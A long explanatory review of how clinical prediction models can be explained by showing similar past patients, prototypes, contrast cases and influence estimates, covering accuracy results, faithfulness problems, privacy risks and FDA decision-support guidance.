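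Clinicians could also change the cohort. A kidney specialist might keep only patients with moderate or severe chronic kidney disease, and the system would recalculate the outcome rate about as fast as a database search. It would record the change for later retraining. If too few comparable patients remained, it would leave the decision to the clinician. Changing the cohort would let clinicians test whether a result depends on patients they consider irrelevant, but they could also keep narrowing the group until the rate matched what they already believed.

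All of this is a proposal, and Zheng reports no measurements of the cohort display. The paper illustrates the proposal with four applications, one of which builds on a kidney-injury predictor adapted for a hospital in Singapore. It also sets out five hypotheses and the results that would refute them. Two of the hypotheses are that predictions will be less reliable for patients with few peers, and that clinicians who see a cohort will make better decisions about when to refer or escalate than clinicians who see only a score.

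*MED-COPILOT*, by contrast, is a working prototype with a public web page. A user enters a case, and the system retrieves similar patients and relevant passages from 643 guidelines issued by the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. A language model can then answer questions about the case. The display marks findings in a retrieved record in yellow or red according to how close they are in meaning to the user's query. This makes similarities easy to see, but a serious condition that only the past patient had may get no colour. A program converts every case to a standard note format before storing it, so the user reads a rewritten record.

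The most useful feature for checking an answer is a pair of switches, one that includes or excludes similar patients and one that does the same for guidelines. A doctor can ask the same question with and without the similar patients and see whether the answer changes.

The developers tested the language model's answers and not the display. In one comparison using GPT-4.1-mini, they measured accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions:

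| Evidence given to the language model | MedQA | Clinical part of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Similar patients | 85.1% | 91.4% |
| Guidelines | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Both | 91.2% | 97.1% |

Similar patients alone helped less than guidelines alone on both sets. When the model wrote treatment plans for 1,000 intensive-care notes, combining the two again produced text closest to the original. No clinicians took part in a trial, and *MED-COPILOT* reports that there is no gold-standard dataset for judging whether a system retrieves the right patients.

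### Single patients and groups

An individual record lets a doctor follow a course of events but doesn't show how common that course is. One memorable case can also weigh too heavily, as it did when doctors prescribed warfarin less often after a patient bled. A group of cases provides a rate, although the rate is very uncertain if the group is small. The group's average can also fail to describe any of its members. If half deteriorate within hours and half never do, a typical time to deterioration doesn't describe either half.

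Zheng calls a list of nearest neighbours a debugging tool but calls a named cohort clinical evidence, because people can read and edit the cohort's definition. This is a good argument for cohorts defined by explicit rules, but a weaker one for cohorts learned by a network, since a label such as "pneumonia in the elderly" describes the members without explaining why the network placed this patient among them. Clinicians would also see summaries rather than raw records, so they could miss a patient who did not belong. CarePre avoids this problem by showing both a group diagram and individual histories, but showing both contributed to the screen's complexity.

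### Cases with a different prediction

Similar patients with the same prediction reveal little about what would change that prediction. A display can therefore add a contrast case, the nearest patient for whom the model made a different prediction. If the woman's contrast case had the same operation and breathing rate but needed no extra oxygen, the doctor could suspect that the need for oxygen changed the prediction. Comparing patients with different outcomes can also help. If the model gave two similar patients the same high risk and only one deteriorated, the comparison may reveal a factor that the model did not account for.

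Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, describe a method called Native Guide that finds contrast cases for time series and then edits them. It first retrieves the nearest series with a different predicted class. It then finds the continuous stretch that most influenced the classification and copies that stretch from the retrieved series into the query series. If the prediction does not change, the program copies a longer stretch. An invented example with hourly lactate values shows the steps:

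| Series | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query patient | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | High |
| Nearest patient with a different prediction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Low |
| Query patient with hour 4 replaced | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | High |
| Query patient with hours 4 and 5 replaced | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Low |

Replacing the last two hours is enough to reverse the prediction. The final row is easier to compare with the query patient than the second row is, because only two values differ. However, no real patient had that course, so there is no recorded outcome for it.

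Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on five small datasets, one of them heartbeat recordings. They compared it with a method that searches for a small change that reverses the prediction, without starting from a real case. For the heartbeats, one automatic check flagged 16% of Native Guide's series as unrealistic, against 50% of the other method's. A second check flagged 26% for Native Guide and 28% for the other method, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the check. The researchers did not test the explanations on users.

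Each heartbeat in that dataset is a single series of 96 values, far simpler than a hospital record. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026) argues that many contrast explanations lose their clinical meaning when there are many variables, because most methods change single features or short stretches without considering which measurements belong together. *UniCoMTE* (2025) explains a classification of a full electrocardiogram by replacing only two to four segments, each from one lead (one electrical view of the heart). Its developers asked practising clinicians to review the results in a questionnaire.

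Contrast cases can also be unstable. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading methods gave very different results after small random changes to the data. Ordinary measurement error could therefore change the explanation a doctor sees. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues also argue that the smallest change that reverses a prediction is a poor guide to treatment, because treatment unfolds over time and has to work through real causes. In the lactate example, no treatment could lower the last two values, which have already been recorded, and a drug that lowered the next one might not treat the underlying illness.

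A simpler option is to show the real contrast patient unedited. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) traces this strategy to Karlsson and colleagues (2020), who reasoned that historical examples are plausible by nature. The real patient has an outcome and a treatment history, but usually differs from the query patient in so many ways that the doctor can't tell which difference mattered. The paper also warns that contrast explanations take extra time and mental effort to assess.

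### Privacy and substitute cases

Showing clinicians more of a past patient's record exposes more about someone not in their care. In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule allows health professionals to use one patient's information to treat another. Hospitals that want to share records more widely can remove identifiers first. One way to do this requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all dates more precise than a year, and grouping ages over 89 together. A display can still give intervals, such as "day 2 after surgery". In the European Union, using health data requires a specific legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation still applies if a hospital replaces a name with a code but can link the code to the person.

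Staff can still recognize past patients after their names are removed. The first past patient in the invented table is a 69-year-old man who went to intensive care with a leak seven hours after the matching moment. A nurse who worked on that ward might recognize him, and would then learn anything else the display contained about him, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. Aligned timelines make this more likely because few patients share the same events in the same order.

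Retrieval can also leak patient data. If each search returns five real records, someone who submits thousands of varied cases can collect a large part of the library. A person who already knows some of a patient's history can enter it and look for a near-perfect match, which would suggest that the patient is in the library and reveal how the illness ended. Patients with rare conditions are especially exposed because few other records resemble theirs. Models that use prototypes have a related problem if the prototypes are real training records, as in the system of Ming, Xu and colleagues. Limiting the number of searches would help, but Zheng notes that the search logs are sensitive too.

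For these reasons, Zheng would show clinicians statistics about the cohort and perhaps a de-identified case composed from its members. These summaries still come from identifiable records, so the same legal safeguards apply. Statistics on a group of three patients can reveal nearly as much as the three records, and comparing statistics for two groups that differ by one person can reveal that person's outcome.

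Artificial cases protect privacy better, but they are weaker evidence. Averaging a patient whose lactate rose from 2 to 6 with one whose lactate fell from 6 to 2 gives a steady 4, a course that neither had. Half the patients in the library of *MED-COPILOT* are simulated. A simulated patient may look entirely realistic, but the outcome comes from the simulator's assumptions. Artificial cases can illustrate what might happen without being evidence that it ever did, and a display should label them clearly.

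### Independent review under the FDA's guidance

In the United States, whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation also affects whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from that definition if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, the developer must intend health professionals to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, describes how the agency interprets the criteria and is final but not legally binding.

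FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the intended users and patients, and the required inputs and their quality. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm and what data they relied on. According to a summary in the National Law Review, developers should also explain the limitations and include patient-specific context in the output. Showing similar patients could supply some of that context, but it would not explain the algorithm or how it was validated. For a retrieval system, that explanation would reasonably include how the program measures distance between patients.

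The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this criterion, however well it explains its predictions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for them. The guidance's examples of software that remains a device include a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours and one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation. A ward model that predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours would very probably remain a device too, however many past patients it displayed. It could still reach hospitals through the FDA's normal device procedures, as the eCART ward score has done.

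The boundary is unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical". Under the criteria for inputs, FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information but a continuous series of the same measurement as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns from a monitoring device does not qualify for the exclusion. A system that matches patients by their continuous monitor readings could therefore fail to qualify even if a doctor can inspect its cases.

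## How do models that predict by comparing cases work?

Similar cases are more useful for checking a prediction if the model used them to make it, as nearest-neighbour and prototype models do.

### Ten similar patients at a Singapore clinic

In *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021) built a nearest-neighbour predictor for people with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. They trained it on the records of 7,041 patients from a public primary-care clinic in Singapore and tested it on another 3,018 from the same clinic. The model predicts whether a patient will develop a complication of the eyes, feet, kidneys or large blood vessels within five years, as about 26% of these patients did.

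The program compares 69 variables, including age, blood pressure and the daily dose of each drug. It rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies it by a weight that three clinicians agreed on. They gave a weight of 10 to the number of years a patient had had each condition, 5 to age and to HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), and 1 to the dose of any single drug. The program then calculates Euclidean distances, which square the weighted differences, so a variable with a weight of 10 counts a hundred times as much as one with a weight of 1. The clinicians may not have intended so large a gap.

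The risk is the share of the ten nearest patients who had a complication, so the model can only ever give eleven different answers.

Fang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than for a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so halving every predicted risk would not change the score.

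| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten similar patients, clinicians' weights | 0.718 | 0.697 to 0.739 |
| Ten similar patients, equal weights | 0.688 | 0.667 to 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 0.695 | 0.672 to 0.718 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.744 to 0.784 |
| Support vector machine | 0.766 | 0.746 to 0.785 |

The clinicians' weights helped, and the similarity model scored slightly higher than logistic regression. But the comparison with logistic regression probably makes the similarity model look better than it is. The support vector machine was linear, so it ranked patients by a weighted sum of their variables, as logistic regression does. A well-fitted logistic regression should therefore have come close to the support vector machine's 0.766. A fairer estimate is that predicting from ten visible patients lowered the AUROC by about 0.05.

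The model also uses data from a single visit. Apart from the years since each diagnosis, it takes no account of the patient's trajectory.

Fang and colleagues built a trial web application around the model. A doctor enters a patient's details and sees the ten most similar patients, each marked green, orange or red according to how they fared over the next five years. The doctor can open a timeline for any of the ten and describe that case to the patient. In a mock consultation, the patient was a 40-year-old man whose HbA1c was 10.0% despite taking two diabetes drugs. Four of the ten similar patients had developed complications. The doctor recommended insulin, citing the timeline of a 59-year-old with almost the same HbA1c who had started insulin, brought the diabetes under control and avoided complications.

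Such stories may well persuade patients, but the doctor chooses which of the ten to tell. Fang and colleagues note that the doctor could instead pick someone who did badly, as a warning. They also suggest that similarity models may need less scrutiny before use, because their output describes what happened to other people, not what will happen to this patient. That argument is unconvincing, because a patient who hears that four in ten people like him had complications will take that as his own risk.

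### ProSeNet and its prototypes

The Singapore model needs the whole case library for every prediction, and people had to choose its weights by hand. ProSeNet, the sequence model that Ming, Xu and colleagues published in 2019, learns its own measure of similarity and needs only a small set of prototypes. Its encoder, a recurrent network, turns a sequence into an embedding. The model then measures the distance d from this embedding to each prototype and converts it into a similarity:

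similarity = exp(−d²)

The similarity is 1 when the embedding and the prototype are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The model multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Suppose a ward model had only two prototypes:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who deteriorated | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.64 |
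| Patient who recovered | 1.5 | 0.22 | −1 | −0.22 |

Without rounding along the way, the contributions add up to a score of 1.41. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.41)) = 0.80

ProSeNet itself does not allow negative weights. It would calculate one score for deterioration (1.64) and another for recovery (0.22), then convert the two scores into probabilities. With two outcomes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the risk is again 0.80.

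A doctor can see from this sum how much each case contributed. Without the patient who recovered, the risk would be 0.84. But a patient who resembles neither prototype has two similarities near 0, which give a score near 0 and a risk of about 0.50. This risk only means that the model has no comparable case, but it looks like a serious warning. The display should therefore show the similarities as well as the risk.

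If training rewarded only accurate predictions, several prototypes could end up nearly identical, or far from any real record. Ming and colleagues therefore penalize pairs of prototypes that are closer than a minimum distance. If the minimum is 1, a pair at a distance of 0.4 incurs a penalty of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and a pair at 1.2 incurs none. Other penalties grow with the distance from each training sequence to its nearest prototype, and from each prototype to its nearest training sequence. A further penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero, so that fewer prototypes contribute to each prediction.

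These penalties bring prototypes near real data, and a step called projection regularly replaces them with real training sequences. The record shown on the screen is then exactly the one used in the calculation. ProSeNet can also shorten the record by dropping events that hardly affect its embedding. On protein sequences, this cut the average prototype from about 275 elements to 131 without a significant loss of accuracy. In a patient's record, it might remove routine entries, although a doctor might want to know what was missing.

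Experts can add, revise or delete prototypes. The program then keeps their choices fixed and retrains the encoder and the weights. A doctor could, for example, delete a prototype whose sudden drop in oxygen came from a loose sensor, which is a more direct correction than an ordinary network allows.

ProSeNet correctly classified 97.7% of single heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs) using 23 prototypes, compared with 98.0% for a similar network without prototypes. Two cardiologists confirmed that its prototypes were meaningful.

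### ProtoECGNet

Classifying single heartbeats is much easier than reading a full ECG, which records the heart from 12 leads for ten seconds and often shows several abnormalities at once. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a prototype network for full ECGs using PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients in the Berlin area, with 71 labels. A cardiologist and an internist grouped the labels by what a doctor has to look at to recognise them, and the researchers trained a separate branch of the network for each group.

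| Branch | Labels | What each prototype covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | The full ten seconds, read as a pattern over time | Atrial fibrillation |
| Shape | 52 | About one second across all 12 leads | Heart attack in one part of the heart wall |
| Global | 3 | The full ten seconds across all 12 leads | Electrolyte disturbance |

In the shape branch, the program slides each prototype along the recording and averages the similarity scores of its five best matches. All three branches use a scaled cosine similarity instead of exp(−d²). A final layer weighs the similarities from all the branches to give a probability for each label.

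Some heart conditions often occur together, so the researchers added a training term that lets prototypes stay close if their labels often occur in the same recordings and separates the others. This raised the average AUROC over the 71 labels from 0.886 to 0.913, slightly below the best ordinary network's 0.925. The plain average depends partly on chance, because a few rare labels had only one positive recording in the test set. When common labels counted for more, the two models were almost level, at 0.907 and 0.908.

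Reviewers from the same two specialties, a cardiologist and an internist, rated each prototype from 1 to 5. The cardiologist gave an average of 4.29 for how well the prototypes represented their diagnoses and 4.48 for clarity. The internist gave 3.59 and 4.73. These scores are good, but they don't show whether the network's matches made sense, because the reviewers saw only the prototypes and their labels, never a new patient's ECG beside the prototype matched to it. The averages also leave out recordings that the reviewers considered mislabelled, although a mislabelled prototype would still affect predictions.

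Two recordings with the same label can match different prototypes, and the difference might reflect a difference in the patients' health. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Learning to Create Refined Interpretable Digital Phenotypes from ECGs*, tested this on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the American hospital database, without retraining the network. They took the first ECG of each admission, found its closest prototypes and looked for associations with clinical phenotypes, which are disease categories derived from the discharge diagnoses. Individual prototypes were more strongly associated with these phenotypes than were the network's own labels or terms from the computer-written ECG reports. This may partly be a statistical effect, because a single prototype matches fewer patients than a label does, and small groups produce extreme results more easily.

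The researchers also predicted the phenotypes directly. The first column of scores is based only on the network's final labels, and the second adds the closest prototypes.

| Discharge diagnosis | AUROC, labels only | AUROC, labels and prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Congestive heart failure | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Sepsis | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The prototypes carry clinical information that the labels leave out. But a cardiologist would not normally diagnose sepsis from an ECG, so the people meant to inspect the prototypes may not be able to see some of this information. MIMIC-IV has no cardiologists' readings of the ECGs, and the researchers could not check whether the matched recordings looked alike.

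### How much of the calculation the cases explain

In ProSeNet and ProtoECGNet, a patient's data can affect the prediction only through the similarities. Anyone with the similarities and weights can recalculate the prediction or work out what it would be without a given case. This is not guaranteed with an explanation added after training.

The guarantee covers only the last step. The encoder that turns a record into an embedding is as hard to interpret as any other network, so a clinician can see that a prototype contributed 1.64 to the sum but not why its similarity was 0.82. The display may also leave out most of the sum. ProtoECGNet has 1,037 prototypes in total, with 5, 18 or 7 per label depending on the branch, but the examples in the paper show only the one with the strongest match.

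Health records pose a further problem, because similarity to a few typical patients may not contain enough information. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Predict and Interpret Health Risk Using EHR through Typical Patients*, trained a network with between 6 and 16 prototypes on three sets of hospital records. When the network predicted from the similarities alone, its AUROC for patients with kidney failure was 0.765. This rose to 0.848 when the network also used the patient's own data, with the similarities only adjusting how much each part of that data counted. For deaths in intensive care, the scores were 0.849 and 0.871, and for sepsis they hardly differed. They recommend the more accurate version, but a doctor cannot reconstruct its predictions from the typical patients.

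### When close embeddings do not look alike

The most serious objection to prototype networks is that two records can be close in the embedding without looking similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with ProtoPNet, an influential image classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. They added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. The network still named the right species, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with very high similarity.

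In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested a more ordinary disturbance by compressing the training pictures of half the species, which leaves faint traces in the images. The network then gave much lower similarity scores to uncompressed pictures of those species, although the two versions looked almost the same to people. It had partly learned to recognise the compression, and its explanations did not reveal this. They warn that such errors are easy to spot in pictures of birds but much harder in medical images.

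Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, measured the gap between people's and models' judgments of similarity, recruiting 50 people online for each study. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's was 0.06, almost zero. People who saw ProtoPNet's explanations accepted 73% of its correct predictions, but they also accepted 54% of its wrong ones. The participants were not bird experts, and a cardiologist looking at ECGs might do better.

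The prototypes in Yu and colleagues' paper suggest that the problem also affects health records. The paper describes the six prototypes for kidney failure and then the group of patients closest to each. The first prototype is a 59-year-old man with diabetes, but the patients in the first group have an average age of 39, 88% are women and only 10% have diabetes. In four of the six groups, most patients are of the opposite sex to their prototype. Unless the two lists are in different orders, these prototypes would mislead a doctor about which patients the network treats as similar.

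### Proposed remedies

Some researchers dispute how large the gap is. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of Kim and colleagues' experiments because people are unreliable when they rate something vague on a fine scale, and because the participants did not see the similarity scores that the model used. These criticisms of the ratings are fair, but they do not affect Hoffmann and colleagues' results, which involved no human ratings.

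One remedy is to show several examples of each prototype so that people can work out what they have in common. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw several examples answered 62.1% of the questions correctly. Those who saw ProtoPNet's single examples answered 51.5% correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing. A ward model could similarly show three or four patients near the same prototype. If all of them had a rising need for oxygen and little else in common, a doctor could guess what the prototype stood for.

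Editing the prototypes can also bring a model's comparisons closer to people's. Ming and colleagues showed people a restaurant review and asked which of three prototype reviews expressed the most similar sentiment. The model's closest prototype was the most popular choice in 61.8% of the questions that had a clear answer. After the researchers replaced 13 prototypes and removed 5, the figure rose to 68.2% with no loss of accuracy. However, almost anyone can judge the sentiment of a restaurant review, and the other two prototypes were chosen at random, which made the question easier.

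A more thorough solution is to compare patients by their measurements, without an embedding. Rana, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare*, did this with health checks of 92,174 people at a Japanese hospital. For each person, their system finds the closest prototypes, adding more until it has at least one healthy and one diseased example. Each prototype's weight is one divided by its distance, and the risk score is the diseased prototypes' share of the total weight. With diseased prototypes at distances of 1 and 2 and a healthy one at 4, the score would be (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.86. The system ranked people more accurately than a Cox model, a standard statistical method for predicting when events occur, for 12 of 17 diseases. Its AUROC was 0.855 against the Cox model's 0.817 for type 2 diabetes, but 0.751 against 0.807 for chronic kidney disease.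 Each person contributed only one visit, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for trajectories, which have far more values to compare, many of them missing.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, use a neural network whose prototypes are short combinations of readable findings. A prototype might be "high creatinine, low haemoglobin", which a doctor can compare directly with the patient's results. To make prototypes readable, the method divides results into categories such as normal and high, so it treats a slightly raised value like a very high one.

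In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find recurring patterns in unlabelled ECGs and then assign these prototypes to diagnoses. Human evaluators rated its prototypes and explanations more favourably than those of a network that had learned from labels throughout. After fine-tuning, it was also more accurate than earlier prototype networks. This suggests that prototypes can become clearer without a loss of accuracy, although favourable ratings are weaker evidence than a test of whether doctors can recognise the matches.

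None of these remedies has eliminated the mismatch between human and computed similarity. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on networks that compare parts of their input with prototypes, and concluded that the problem remains unresolved. Only four of the papers dealt with sequences, compared with 42 on images. Training on deliberately disturbed examples makes the matches more stable, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy.

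Elhadri and colleagues also recommend changing one feature of the input at a time to see whether the prototype still matches. A clinical version could replace a patient's rising lactate with a normal value and recalculate the similarity to each prototype. If the similarity to a patient with sepsis hardly changed, the doctor would know that lactate was not the reason for the match, even if both patients had the same rise. Because the test uses the model's own calculation, the doctor does not have to guess from the two records what they have in common. However, someone has to choose which features to change, and a normal lactate value when everything else points to sepsis may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

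## Do the cases shown reveal why the model made its prediction?

A nearest-neighbour model calculates its prediction from the cases shown, as does the final step of a prototype network. With most clinical sequence predictors, a separate program finds the cases after the model has made its prediction, and they may have had little influence on it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. A display of past patients can be interpreted in two ways. One is that the model treats a past patient and the query patient alike, computing nearly the same internal numbers, called an embedding, for both. The other is that the past patient helped to cause the prediction, because the network would have predicted something else if developers had trained it without that record. Either can be true without the other. A patient admitted after training ended may have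 the same embedding as the query patient but cannot have influenced the network. A training patient with an unusual clinical course may have shifted the predictions for many people he does not resemble.

### Searching with something other than the model

The first claim fails if the search compares patients by their raw data. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* gives the example of a decision tree whose first rule splits transactions at $10,000. Two transactions can differ only slightly in amount but fall on opposite sides of that split, so the model applies different rules to them. Similarly, a ward model that splits patients at a lactate of 4 could handle patients with values of 3.9 and 4.1 very differently, although a search on raw data would rate them as nearly identical.

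The fraud researchers therefore also compared transactions by their SHAP values, so that two transactions count as close if the same features raised or lowered their scores by similar amounts. This often worked best in simulations of an analyst using the neighbours to judge alerts. But two cases with similar SHAP values can have quite different data, which makes the resemblance harder for a person to see.

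A search can also use an embedding from a different network. Developers might prefer this because a general text model, or one trained on doctors' ratings, finds patients who look more alike. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) warn that such a display becomes "persuasion rather than justification". The cases look convincing, but the model that made the prediction never compared them. Liu and colleagues trained a single embedding both to classify images and to match people's judgments of similarity. When shown examples selected with this embedding, laypeople correctly classified 79.1% of chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, clearly more than with examples selected using an ordinary classifier.

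Even when the search uses the right embedding, plotting the results on a flat screen can be misleading. The Dutch fraud tool places cases by multidimensional scaling, which preserves distances only roughly. In an embedding of several hundred numbers, four patients can easily all be equally far from one another, but on a flat screen at most three points can. If the program puts the four at the corners of a square, patients on opposite corners appear 41% further apart than those along a side. Printing the original distance beside each patient would avoid this mistake.

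### Outcome-matched retrieval

Some displays show only similar patients whose outcome matches the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues formally define such a case as the nearest neighbour among training cases with the predicted label. Studies with clinicians have also used this kind of display, including one on intensive-care notes and one on gestational diabetes. It leaves out similar patients who had a different outcome, so clinicians don't see the evidence against the prediction.

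Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, and the display has room for three cases. The library, in order of distance, looks like this:

| Rank | Distance | Outcome | On the outcome-matched display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.10 to 0.13 | All survived | No |
| 4 | 0.14 | Died | Yes |
| 5 to 8 | 0.15 to 0.19 | All survived | No |
| 9 | 0.20 | Died | Yes |
| 10 | 0.21 | Survived | No |
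| 11 to 16 | 0.22 to 0.29 | All survived | No |
| 17 | 0.31 | Died | Yes |

The clinician sees three similar patients who all died, and they appear to support the model's prediction. But eight of the ten nearest patients survived, so the program had to go to rank 17 to find a third patient who died. That patient is three times as far away as the nearest patient. An unfiltered display of the three nearest patients would have shown three survivors.

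If the model had predicted survival for the same patient, outcome matching would have shown the three survivors at the top of the list. The outcomes shown match whatever the model predicts, so the match is not evidence that the prediction is right.

The meaning of the eight survivors depends on the predicted risks. If the model gave the query patient and all ten neighbours a risk of about 80%, two deaths suggest that it overestimates the risk for such patients. If it gave the query patient 80% and the neighbours 20%, the search missed whatever raised the query patient's risk. If "predicts death" only means that a risk of 20% crossed an alarm threshold of 10%, two deaths in ten match the model's estimate, and a display of three deaths greatly exaggerates the danger. A clinician can distinguish these situations only if the display includes the survivors and the model's prediction for each neighbour.

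Liu and colleagues also describe a more neutral display that shows the nearest case with each outcome and leaves out the prediction. This prevents the worst distortion, but the clinician still sees one death and one survivor whether eight of the ten neighbours survived or two did.

They also tested a persuasive display, which shows the nearest case with the predicted label and the furthest case with the other label. A simulated user labelled pictures of two fictional insects, looking only at irrelevant features. This user chose the right label 76% of the time with the neutral display and 100% of the time with the persuasive one. The model was always right, so 100% accuracy means the user followed it every time. Cases selected this way would presumably have persuaded the user to accept a wrong prediction just as often.

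### Neighbours in the last layer

The simplest way to keep retrieval close to the model is to compare embeddings from the predictor's own last layer before the output. In most networks, the final step multiplies this embedding by a list of weights a, adds a constant and converts the resulting score into a probability. The scores of two patients can then differ by no more than this:

difference in score ≤ ‖a‖ × distance between the embeddings

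Very close neighbours must therefore get nearly the same prediction. The method takes little computation because the program runs each library patient through the network once and stores the embedding, though it has to repeat this whenever developers retrain the model.

A network trained to predict death can place patients with different illnesses close together if their risks are equal. Close embeddings therefore show that the model treats two patients alike, but not whether it does so for the same reason.

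### Influence functions

The second claim, that a past patient helped to cause the prediction, concerns training. A direct check would be to retrain the model without that patient and see what changes. Doing this for every patient in the Chicago data of Kotula and colleagues would take 284,302 training runs, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes such retraining as typically infeasible. Influence functions, a method from robust statistics, estimate the result from the finished model:

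I(z, q) = −∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

z is a training patient, q is the query patient, and ℓ is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how a patient's loss changes with small changes in each of the network's weights. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss over all training patients curves. I(z, q) estimates how fast the query patient's loss would change if z counted slightly more in training. Removing z, one of n training patients, changes how much it counts by −1/n, so the estimated change in the query patient's loss is −I(z, q)/n.

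Suppose a model has a single weight, the two gradients are 0.5 and 0.8, H is 2 and there are 1,000 training patients. Then I is −(0.5 × 0.8)/2 = −0.2, and removing the training patient would raise the query patient's loss by 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002. Nobody yet knows the query patient's outcome, so the program uses the predicted outcome to calculate the loss. A rise in loss then means the model would be slightly less confident of its prediction without this training patient.

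*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method to modern machine learning, found that its estimates for logistic regression closely matched the results of actual retraining. But the mathematics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared how influence estimates ranked training cases with the ranking obtained by retraining. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training penalised large weights and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also made the estimates worse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) accepts that influence estimates often fail to match retraining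 and proposes judging them against a different quantity.

Part of the difficulty is that retraining on the same data can produce different models, because networks start from random weights and see the data in random order. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that this randomness often hides the effect of a single training case. They recommend trusting influence estimates only for pairs of cases where the effect persists across training runs, and such pairs were rare. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, redefine the goal as predicting how the whole range of possible models would shift when the training data change.

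*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. It then estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data, calculating the influence function exactly by working backwards through every training step. For an image classifier, it predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data with a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions were less accurate for larger removals, which went up to 20% of the data.

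This largely solves the problem of accuracy for small changes, but explaining each case takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. A hospital explaining 100 alarms a day would need as much computing as 300 to 500 training runs daily. The calculation also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures must be modified first. The method therefore suits an investigation of one serious error better than a bedside display.

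Patient trajectories also complicate the analysis because each measurement depends on earlier ones. *TimeInf* (2024) extends influence functions to such data. It measures how much time points contribute, which could help developers find a faulty stretch of monitoring but does not by itself identify influential patients.

### Gradient similarity

A measure that needs less computation leaves out the Hessian and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is high if training on the past patient would change the network's weights in the same direction as training on the query patient. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 measures of relevance in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* and recommended this one. The program needs a gradient for every library patient, each with as many entries as the network has weights, so storage can become a problem.

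Using the cosine removes the effect of gradient size. Without that step, a few training cases with very large gradients ranked as the most relevant to many unrelated queries. Influence functions had the same fault. In a clinical library, those cases would tend to be patients whose outcome the model got badly wrong, such as a low-risk patient who died suddenly. Clinicians might then see the same patient shown for many unrelated alarms.

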